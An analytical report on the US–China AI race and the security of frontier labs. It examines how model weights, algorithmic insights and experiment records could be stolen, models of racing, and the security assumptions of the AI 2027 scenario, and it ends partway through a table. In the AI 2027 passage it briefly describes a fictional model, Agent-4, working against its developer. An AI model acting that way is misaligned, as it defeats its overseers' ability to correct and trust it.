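# The US–China AI race, lab security and the loss of a lead through theft

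## The two countries' labs, the lead between them and what can be stolen

The US–China AI race is the competition between American and Chinese companies, backed by their governments, to build the most capable AI systems and get them used around the world. A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Most estimates put the American frontier labs some months ahead of the Chinese ones. Many people in AI policy worry that the race puts this lead at risk, because labs in a hurry may neglect security, and a thief may then copy their work and close the gap before anyone notices.

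Suppose an American lab believes it is nine months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival. Its best model is unreleased, and it plans to spend four of those months on safety tests. The rival has already stolen a copy of the model and is running it in a data centre outside the United States. The lab has not noticed the theft. Its own files are still in place, and the public rankings still show the rival well behind because the rival has no reason to publish what it took. The lab therefore continues its tests, unaware that it has lost its lead.

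### The labs in late 2026

The leading American labs are Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), Meta and xAI. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* lists the main Chinese labs as DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu (GLM), MiniMax and Moonshot (Kimi).

The American labs' lead narrowed and then widened again during 2026. In July Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, judged that K3 practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. By late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi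 K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and part of the difference arose because the Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests. Estimates of how far the Chinese labs trail range from about three to nine months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent in October.

Moonshot itself says that K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A Chinese blogger, whose post ChinaTalk published in translation as *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, placed K3 a full generation behind Anthropic's best model.

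The debate about security depends on how many months one side leads by, which index points and percentages don't measure. Lead time is the number of months the trailing side needs to reach what the leading side can do now. If a lab finishes a model in January and its rival would match it in October by its own efforts, the lead time in January is nine months. This figure is a forecast of the rival's speed, so it shrinks whenever the rival gets faster by any means.

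Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China, because a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Qian quotes this argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports that people in Washington had no clear answer when asked how far ahead would be far enough. An undetected theft would make matters worse, since a government could then slow development for longer than its actual lead allowed.

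### Why there is more to steal on the American side

The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* describes top American models as mostly closed and comparable Chinese ones as mostly open. Closed and open models differ in who holds the weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A closed lab keeps the file on its own servers and sells access to the model's answers, while an open-weight lab publishes the file for anyone to download.

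Keeping weights closed protects the American labs' very large investments. It also lets the labs keep their safeguards in place, watch for misuse and ban customers. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards.

Chinese labs have their own reasons for releasing open weights, which Lohn (2026) traces to a different race in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission. Lohn argues that American companies compete to build the most capable system at any cost, while Chinese companies compete for reach with free models that are good enough for many uses. Open weights help them reach more users because they can distribute the models abroad without an export licence, and foreign companies can run them on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone. El Financiero reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase all run Chinese models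 on local servers. Openness also wins support from other companies. When Washington considered restricting open models after the K3 release, Nvidia, Microsoft and many others signed a letter defending them, and a blogger in ChinaTalk doubts that they would have done so for a closed K3. Xi Jinping has publicly backed the open approach.

American labs can study much of their Chinese rivals' best work by downloading it, while Chinese labs have no lawful way to get the weights of Claude or GPT. Moonshot, for example, published K3's weights together with a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), so nobody needs to steal those weights. Chinese labs still have secrets, including their training data and whatever they have not yet released.

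### What a thief can take

**Weights and checkpoints.** Stolen weights are most valuable right after the theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study by the American research organisation RAND, describes them as a capability that the thief can use at once, by running the model, training it further for a special purpose and profiting from it without doing any research. *No one is safe* (ProtoThema, 2026) notes that the thief also avoids the billions of dollars that training costs and can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

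A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model. An intelligence agency or a research team can make do with a modest number, while a commercial service for millions of people needs a great many. Covino and Delaney point out in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* (The Cipher Brief) that a thief could partly get round a shortage by using the stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones, as DeepSeek did with its own R1 model.

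Stealing a model's weights gives a rival a temporary advantage. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and a rival is on course to match it in October. If the rival copies the weights in March, it gets the model seven months earlier than it could have built one as good. If the American lab then finishes a stronger model in June, the rival falls behind again, unless it steals again or has used the copy to speed up its own research.

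A checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, is usually less capable than the finished model. It is useful to a thief who has enough chips and skill to finish the training and wants to skip the part the lab has already done.

**Algorithmic insights** are the techniques and know-how that let a lab train or run better models with the same computing power. Stealing one doesn't give the thief a working model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole it before it was published could have made each later model markedly more useful, and the advantage would have compounded with each generation.

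Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year of improvements multiplies the effect of a chip by 2 to the power 12/8, or about 2.8. A lab that obtained a full year of a rival's improvements, and could apply them all, would need roughly a third of the chips for the same result. That saving is attractive to labs under American export controls. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs* of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the coming algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. He also argued that labs had to protect these breakthroughs years before the weights of any very powerful model existed, because researchers were already making the discoveries.

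Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name six properties that decide how easily an insight leaks and how much a thief would want it. Take a secret training recipe that lets a lab reach a given capability with far less computing power:

| Property | Question | The training recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information does it contain? | A set of techniques and settings that an employee can paste into a chat message |
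| Access | Who needs it for their work? | The training team, and in part the team that chooses the data |
| Medium | Where does it exist? | In code, in internal documents and in its developers' heads |
| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from the model? | Hardly, if it leaves no mark on the model's behaviour |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models and hardware? | Yes, if the thief trains similar models on similar chips |
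| Shelf life | How long until it is obsolete or someone else finds it? | Anything from weeks to years |

Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard an insight is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how useful it is to a thief. A valuable insight can be hard to protect. The attention mechanism behind modern language models was a compact idea, and specialists at RAND's workshop thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call. By contrast, the weights of a model like Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would fill nearly three terabytes at one byte per parameter.

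A stolen training recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. A thief who lacks them can only sell the recipe or use it to fix some narrow weakness. Chinese labs have less of all three than American labs do. Qian reports that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese labs still buy specialised data from outside for the later stages of training, which use a growing share of the leading labs' computing power.

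Chips are the tightest limit on Chinese labs. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic is not a neutral source, since it competes with the Chinese labs and wants tighter chip controls. But Qian, who thinks much of the American alarm about China is misplaced, also treats the supply of chips and memory as the binding constraint. If that is right, stolen insights are very useful to the handful of Chinese labs that can already train large models and of very little use to anyone else.

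**Code and experiment results**, along with checkpoints and internal models, are a lab's intermediate results, the valuable work it has not released. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, which excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The two figures measure different things, and the hardware served more than one model, but the gap suggests that much of the expense lies in finding out what works. A thief with another lab's experiment records could avoid repeating many of its failed experiments.

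A thief needs its own working lab, with similar methods, to use stolen code or experiment records. Stolen code becomes outdated as the owner rewrites the original. A record of failed experiments probably stays useful as long as both labs pursue the same approach.

Thieves used to be unable to steal know-how. Lohn gives the example of the machines that print advanced chips, which are hard to build from stolen designs and harder to keep running, because the necessary experience is spread across teams of engineers. Companies are now writing down that kind of experience so that AI agents can use it, and thieves can copy what is written down. AI labs also hold information about thousands of unrepaired flaws that their models have found in other people's software. A list of these flaws would be very valuable to any intelligence service, but only until the flaws were repaired.

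**A model's answers.** The last asset can be taken without a break-in. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, which several leading Chinese labs deny. Distillation transfers only part of the stronger model's ability, and the developer still needs a decent model of its own and the chips to train it. The gain lasts until the next release, when the developer has to start collecting answers again. Distillation also works only on models that answer questions from outsiders.

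### Why unreleased models matter most

That ceiling matters more as labs keep more of their best work internal. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, gives two reasons why they do. Every model spends months in testing before its release. Once a model can write code and carry out research, it may also be worth more to its owner as a private tool than as a product, since selling it would give competitors the same help.

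Events in 2026 bore this out. In August Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", a system apparently stronger than its most powerful released model. Its staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, but the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Three months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. It said that an unreleased version of Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem for more than 150 years, and that employees were debating whether future models of this strength would ever be safe to release. Withholding a model for safety reasons has the same effect on a thief's incentives as withholding it for any other reason.

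If a Chinese lab matches each American model nine months after its release, and the American lab holds its best model back for four months, the Chinese lab gains at most nine months by stealing the weights at release, but thirteen by stealing them on the day the model is finished. Delaney and Acharya likewise argue that to move from fast follower to the front, a country would have to take the internal models "hot off the GPU racks". Stealing a model would also show China what it can do. When Lohn testified in April 2026, outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos model, so China had no other way to learn its capabilities.

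Delaney and Acharya worry more about the theft of a model that can automate AI research. A thief could use it to build its successors, so the gain would no longer run out after a few months. They suggest that China's energy supply and readiness to build at scale could then tip the balance of technological power in China's favor. Qian's objection is strong here, because electricity cannot replace missing chips, and an automated researcher needs chips both to run and to carry out its experiments. Stealing such a model would speed China up, perhaps a great deal, but the side with more computing power would get more research out of the same software.

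Keeping a model internal removes some risks, especially distillation, but it does little to stop an intruder or a disloyal employee. Covino and Delaney warn that it could also leave Chinese hackers knowing more about the strongest American models than American officials do. The officials might learn what a model can do only after someone has used it against them.

The theft of model weights is harder to notice than the theft of hardware. A stolen rack of chips leaves an empty space in the data centre and a job that will not run, but someone who copies a file of weights leaves the owner with the weights, the chips, the staff and the customers. The owner loses only exclusive possession of the model, which no inventory will show. The detection lag, the time between a theft and its discovery, therefore depends on records of who opened and moved the files, or on luck. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues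 imagine a lab without such records, where one employee pastes the full training recipe into a chat channel that dozens of colleagues can read, another downloads it to a laptop, and nobody at the lab can afterwards find out how many copies exist.

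## What models of races predict about security and theft

Economists and political scientists have been modelling AI races since at least 2013. Most of their models are about whether a developer that fears losing will skip safety precautions against an accident. The classic race models leave out theft, but they are still relevant to it because security work, like safety work, takes time, and simple arithmetic shows when that time is worth spending.

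### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so adding safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

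A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ determines how much skill matters. When μ is large, the teams usually differ a lot in skill, so cutting corners rarely changes who wins. When μ is close to zero, the team that cuts the most corners wins.

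Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Every team then picks the same s and wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s·e, so the team gains ε·s·e/μ.
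- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n.

The team stops cutting safety when the two are equal, at s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the team keeps full safety. More teams and more enmity both lower safety.

When each team knows only its own capability x, it picks s = x/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams gamble most. When everyone knows everything, the leader looks only at its gap Δ over the second team and picks s = Δ/e. At that level the second team no longer gains by cutting its own precautions. Both formulas also stop at 1. With μ = 1.5, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

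| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

In every case compared, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', a result that surprised the researchers. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to take risks. Adding teams also raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a great deal. In that case, a larger field makes it more likely that a strong and careful team wins.

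Newer models reach similar results about competition in other ways. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms shift towards speed. In a large enough market, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

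Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule. Each lab gains from arriving early and bears only part of the added danger from its speed. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. Leaks should therefore weaken a lab's motive to race, at least if the lab knows about them.

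### When a small lead decides the race

Armstrong and colleagues let the highest score win every time. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and the first wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

where k is a state's capability minus its safety, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 52 percent of the time at m = 1, 73 percent at m = 10 and 98 percent at m = 40.

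More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in precautions then greatly improves a competitor's odds of winning. The race for the atomic bomb, for example, grew more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the American government to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it raised spending drastically.

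Luck also changes the result about information. States that can see each other's capabilities take more care if they are far apart and cut precautions sharply if they are nearly level. The first effect is larger unless the race is very decisive, so open knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge. In the paper's main simulation, private knowledge becomes safer when m, the measure of decisiveness, rises above about 6.

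In these models, a theft would shrink the leader's gap. Suppose a theft cuts the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 in the version where everyone knows everything, with e = 1. If the leader finds out, it lowers its safety level from 0.8 to 0.2, which makes the race more dangerous. If it doesn't find out, it keeps its safety level at 0.8, and the thief wins with any safety level below 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this case, but these results follow from their rules.

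*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, adds another reason for concern about theft. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind holds off from using a risky technology unless it catches up. Theft could help that state catch up and so lead it to use the technology.

### Where safety can stand for security

A month of security work takes as much engineering time away from capability as a month of safety work, so the pressures that lead a lab to skip safety tests should also lead it to put off security work. Poor security can also cause some of the same harms as poor safety. If a careless developer steals a dangerous model and causes an accident, everyone suffers, as in the race models.

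In race models, a disaster harms every team equally, whereas most thefts would harm the victim and help the thief. A lab therefore has a selfish reason to protect its weights that it lacks for precautions that benefit everyone. Although cutting safety raises a lab's own score in the models, cutting security may raise its rival's. The models therefore probably overstate how readily a lab would neglect security when its closest competitor is also the likely thief, but this correction doesn't apply if that competitor is another American company.

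In these models, disaster can happen only after someone has built the AI, but a theft can happen at any time and changes the contestants' positions while they are still racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave espionage to future research.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, comes closer to modelling theft. The trailing country advances in two ways: through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes a fixed share δ of the gap G each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

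ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn, so a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than one might expect. In Gan's main case the follower is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of its progress at the start.

Gan then halves the rate of diffusion to represent better protection of algorithmic insights, and the catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, to represent restrictions on chips, raises it only to 13.3. This doesn't prove that security slows a follower more than chip controls do. Gan took the six and twelve months from a scenario and derived the 81 percent from them, so none of these figures is a measurement. Knowledge also spreads through published papers and people who change jobs, which a lab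 can do little about, so halving all diffusion would take much more than good lab security.

In some of these models, secrecy can make a race harder to avoid or stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. If the danger is moderate, racing and holding back can each be stable. Holding back is harder to sustain when firms hide their newest capabilities until release, because a firm that breaks restraint can build a bigger lead before the other responds. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that each learn only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes self-enforcing.

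Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, suggests a way for labs to be both open and secure. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists what governments and the public most need to know, such as the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. This information overlaps very little with the trade secrets a thief would want, so a lab could disclose it and still protect those secrets.

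### Attackers who respond to the defence

Accidents don't adapt to precautions, but thieves do. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models this for cybersecurity in general. In simplified form, the chance of a break-in is

q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + D))

where q₀ is the chance before either side invests in AI tools, h is the boost that the attacker's tools give to the attack, and D is the strength of the defender's investment. The attacker's tools raise h and also wear down D.

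Take some made-up numbers. With q₀ = 0.4, an unimproved attacker (h = 1) and D = 5, the chance of a break-in falls from 40 percent to 10 percent. If the attacker then raises h to 1.5 and halves D, the chance rises to 22 percent. A stronger defence gives the attacker more reason to invest, because there is more to defeat, until the defence is so strong that further effort achieves less and less.

In Majumdar and Chavan's *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender moves first and divides its money between finding weaknesses before an attack and repairing them afterwards. Faster repair can shorten a compromise without making it less likely. The paper studies attacks on AI systems already in use, where a shorter compromise does less harm. Repair does little for a lab whose weights have been stolen, since the thief keeps the copy. It would do much more against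 an intruder who reads a lab's internal documents month after month, because shutting the intruder out protects the lab's later discoveries.

### When a security delay pays for itself

How long a delay should a lab accept for better security? The calculation below is illustrative, and its probabilities are not estimates.

A lab leads its Chinese rival by L months. If a theft succeeds, the lead falls to R months, however long it was before, because the thief copies the lab's latest work. Without extra security the chance of theft is p0, and the expected lead is

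(1 − p0)·L + p0·R

Security work takes s months, during which the lab makes no other progress, and cuts the chance of theft to p1. The expected lead becomes

(1 − p1)·(L − s) + p1·R

The second expression is larger than the first when

s < (p0 − p1)(L − R) / (1 − p1)

as long as R is no larger than L − s, so that a theft never lengthens the lead.

Take L = 9, R = 2, p0 = 0.4 and p1 = 0.1. The limit is 0.3 × 7 / 0.9, or about 2.3 months. A delay of 1.4 months is well within it and raises the expected lead from 6.2 months to about 7.0. Other inputs give quite different limits:

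| Case | L | R | p0 | p1 | Longest delay that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 9 months | 2 months | 40% | 10% | 2.3 months |
| Less effective measures | 9 months | 2 months | 40% | 30% | 1.0 month |
| Theft unlikely anyway | 9 months | 2 months | 10% | 5% | 0.4 months |
| Short lead | 3 months | 2 months | 40% | 10% | 0.3 months |

The last row gives some support to the claim that racing leads labs to neglect security. A lab that is barely ahead has little lead to lose to theft, so by this measure it should spend almost no time protecting that lead.

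People who disagree about security often disagree about these inputs. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* describes a camp that thinks either that labs can't keep sophisticated state attackers out (p1 is close to p0) or that they could do so only by slowing research too much (s is very large). Brundage grants that the problem is hard but thinks protection is sometimes worth the slowdown, especially for weights. Security can also slow research continuously instead of pausing it once. For example, rules that slow research by 10 percent delay it by 1.2 months over a year.

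R depends on what the thief takes. It may be close to zero if the thief takes a finished model and has enough chips, and larger if the thief takes a training recipe and still has to train a model with it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a developer could still lose a substantial part of its lead to operations less ambitious than stealing weights.

The formula leaves out the attacker's response. If the new defences provoke the attacker into the effort assumed in the example based on Bono's model, p1 is 22 percent instead of 10, and the limit drops from 2.3 months to 1.6. Gan's model of diffusion raises the limit, because a leader six months ahead can stop for twelve months before the follower catches up, and so loses, on average, only half a month of its lead for each month it pauses.

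The average lead may also be the wrong thing to maximise. Suppose a government wants a lead of at least four months so that it has time for safety testing before a dangerous model comes into use. The security work raises its chance of having that time from 60 percent to 90 percent, even if the work causes a delay of up to five months, which is more than double the limit above.

### Why a lab would still spend too little

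If an American competitor is two months behind the lab, a delay of 1.4 months cuts the lab's lead over that competitor to 0.6 months. The loss is certain, and customers will see it in the next round of releases. In return, the expected lead over China grows by 0.84 months, but the whole country shares that benefit, including the competitor, which gave up nothing.

The lab benefits from the delay only if it values a month of lead over China about 1.7 times as much as a month of lead over its American competitor (1.4 divided by 0.84). The country doesn't lose when one American lab gains on another, so it should want the delay either way. A lab can therefore underinvest in security even if its managers take the threat seriously and calculate correctly.

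A three-month delay makes the conflict clearer. The lab would lose first place, but the country would lose only two months of its lead, because the second lab would then have the best American model. If that lab kept its own work safe, the expected national lead would be about 6.6 months, compared with the original 6.2.

But the second lab may not keep its work safe. Bono argues that an attacker facing many defenders picks the target with the best combination of weakness and value, so each defender's security works partly by diverting attacks to others. Suppose the first lab takes its 1.4 months and the thief turns to the competitor, with the same 40 percent chance of success as before. The stolen work is 0.6 months behind the best American model, so a successful theft leaves the United States 2.6 months ahead. The expected national lead is then 0.6 × 7.6 + 0.4 × 2.6, or 5.6 months, which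 is less than before anyone improved security.

If both labs accept the 1.4-month delay, neither loses ground to the other and the thief has no easier target. Neither lab can ensure this alone, which is the argument for a common rule. RAND reviewed the security rules of other high-risk industries, including nuclear, chemical and health care, and found that oversight bodies had created them because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

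Bono similarly expects companies to share too little information about attacks, because a company that warns the others bears the burden while everyone benefits. This argument rests on general economic reasoning, and Bono has not derived it formally for many defenders.

### The arithmetic of an unnoticed loss

The discussion so far assumes that the lab knows the odds of theft. Suppose instead that a theft has already happened and the lab doesn't know. It believes it is nine months ahead, so it spends four months on safety work and expects to still be five months ahead afterward. But its true lead is two months. The rival catches up halfway through the safety work, and by the end the lab is two months behind. If the lab had known about the theft, it could have done almost two months of safety work and stayed ahead.

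According to Gan, a country that has paused under an agreement must be able to detect a rival's secret advance and respond to it in less time than the rival needs to catch up. If the lab in the example needs a month to restart development, it has to discover the theft within a month of stopping.

The time available to detect cheating can also shrink without any visible change. In Gan's main case, the follower's supply of chips keeps growing during the pause, so after a year it would need only 8.6 months to catch up, down from 12. An inspection system that takes ten months to find cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

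The harm from being two months behind depends on how fast the rival can do its own research, because once it passes the lab it has nothing left to copy. In Gan's calibration, the rival's research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's speed, so in two months it would get only as far as the lab gets in about eight days, and the lab could soon retake the lead. A rival with equal chips and skill would be a full two months ahead and hard to catch. The example therefore describes a serious danger if the rival lacked only knowledge, but a much smaller one if it is short of chips.

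### Stolen insights as computing power

The more months of research stolen algorithmic insights cover, the more chips they save the thief. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, slightly faster than the historical rate of about 2.8 times, stealing t months of insights multiplies a lab's effective computing power by 3^(t/12). Three months of insights multiply it by 1.3, six months by 1.7 and nine months by 2.3. A lab with 100,000 chips that obtained nine months of a rival's insights could do work that used to take it about 228,000 chips.

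A lab can't steal more months of insights than it is behind. Offsetting a rival's fourfold advantage in chips would take about 15 months of stolen insights, so a lab that is nine months behind can't do it by theft alone. A lab also gains nothing from stealing insights it has already found. Toner warns against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese progress rests solely on theft, because Chinese AI scientists and engineers are innovative.

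Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power. Gan assumes that a lab has to quadruple its research computing to double its pace. On that assumption, stealing nine months of insights would still make the thief's research about 1.5 times as fast, which is a large gain given that the insights might fit into a few documents.

### Whether both countries run the same race

All of this assumes that the two sides want the same thing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, has two players competing for AGI and treats this as a fair description of the United States and China, though it allows that the real race may have more. If Lohn is right that Chinese companies compete for reach with cheap models that are good enough, that would undermine the assumption.

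Lohn warns Americans against assuming that China shares their fixation on the most advanced systems. Lohn points out that the Chinese government blocks American AI services, and that after the US loosened its controls on AI chips in late 2025, Chinese buyers had bought none of the newly permitted chips by April 2026. A government sprinting to AGI would presumably have taken the chips, but Lohn says Beijing prefers to build up domestic suppliers even if that means shortages for a while.

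Some evidence, including some of Lohn's own, points the other way. Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, and Beijing has worked hard to recruit AI researchers from abroad. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, have both publicly named AGI as their company's goal. But declaring a goal does not commit a company to it, and a company may pursue AGI while its government cares more about putting cheap models in every factory. Situational Awareness forecast in 2024 that the governments of America's adversaries would "wake up to AGI" within a few years and then do whatever it took to get into the labs. The unbought chips suggest that Beijing had not reached that point by the spring of 2026.

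If Lohn is right, the race is less decisive than the models assume, and a lead of a few months matters less. Theft would still be attractive, because a lab that competes on price could use a stolen American model to improve the models it gives away, and the victim would lose customers and influence abroad. Lohn describes Chinese incentives to steal as mixed, which would mean a lower p0 than in a race to AGI, though still well above zero.

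American labs may cut corners anyway, because their behaviour depends on the race they believe they are in. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build long-range missiles. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

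## What scenarios and strategic arguments assume about a stolen lead

A scenario has to include details that a general argument can leave vague, such as who steals what, in which month, and what the thief can then do with it. This is useful because a reader can change one assumption and work out what else would change, though the scenario is not evidence that a theft will happen.

### The theft in AI 2027

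The best-known example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-writers published it in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. The writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

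By mid-2026 in the story, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. Beijing begins to merge its companies' AI research and plans to steal OpenBrain's model weights. Chinese spies pick up algorithmic secrets all the time, but the weights are harder to steal because they are a file of several terabytes on a guarded server. The planners think they may get only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security. They could steal Agent-1, OpenBrain's current model, and speed up Chinese research by nearly 50 percent, or wait for a better model and risk being unable to steal it.

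In the AI 2027 scenario, China's intelligence agencies wait for a more advanced model before stealing one from OpenBrain. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research, and keeps it internal. About 200 of its researchers and 50 officials know what the model can do, and so do several Chinese spies. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that many of the spies act under pressure, for instance because they have family in China. China steals the model's weights in February. An AI agent that monitors OpenBrain's network traffic notices an unusual transfer the same morning, and the company's leaders tell the White House.

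In AI 2027, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The simplest protection would be to close every fast connection out of the data centres, but the centres involved in training have to exchange weights. OpenBrain therefore monitors the connections between those centres more closely and closes most of the others. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already put 40 percent of its AI computing power in one site cut off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

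In AI 2027, DeepCent has OpenBrain's best model after the theft but only about half its computing power, on a mix of mostly weaker chips. OpenBrain puts thousands of copies of Agent-2 to work and has Agent-3 by March. In August, DeepCent is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace and is two months behind.

After the theft, DeepCent's gap with OpenBrain has shrunk from six months to two in calendar time, but it has grown when measured in algorithmic progress. Six months at the speed of early 2026, 1.5 times normal, amounted to nine months of ordinary progress. OpenBrain's research runs at 10 times normal speed in June and 25 times in August, so two months of it amount to between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress.

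In AI 2027, the theft uses up the time in which OpenBrain could have stopped to examine its own model. In September its safety team finds signs that a new model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and asks to suspend it. The leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a joint committee of executives and officials hears the same argument, and the story splits into two endings, one where OpenBrain slows down and one where it races on. AI 2027 doesn't show what OpenBrain would have done with a six-month lead, and the company might have raced anyway.

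### The security forecast behind the story

*Security Forecast*, a supplement by co-writer Romeo Dean (2025), explains the security assumptions using RAND's five security levels, which rate a lab by the most capable attacker it can withstand. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 the standard operations of state agencies. A lab at level 5 can withstand a state's top-priority operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

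Dean applies the scale separately to weights and to algorithmic secrets. A lab reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping that level's attacker from stealing them within two months. For secrets, the lab must have the same chance of losing no more than one kilobyte of the ten most useful kilobytes from the past month's research. Dean's assumptions for OpenBrain are:

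| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security level, weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
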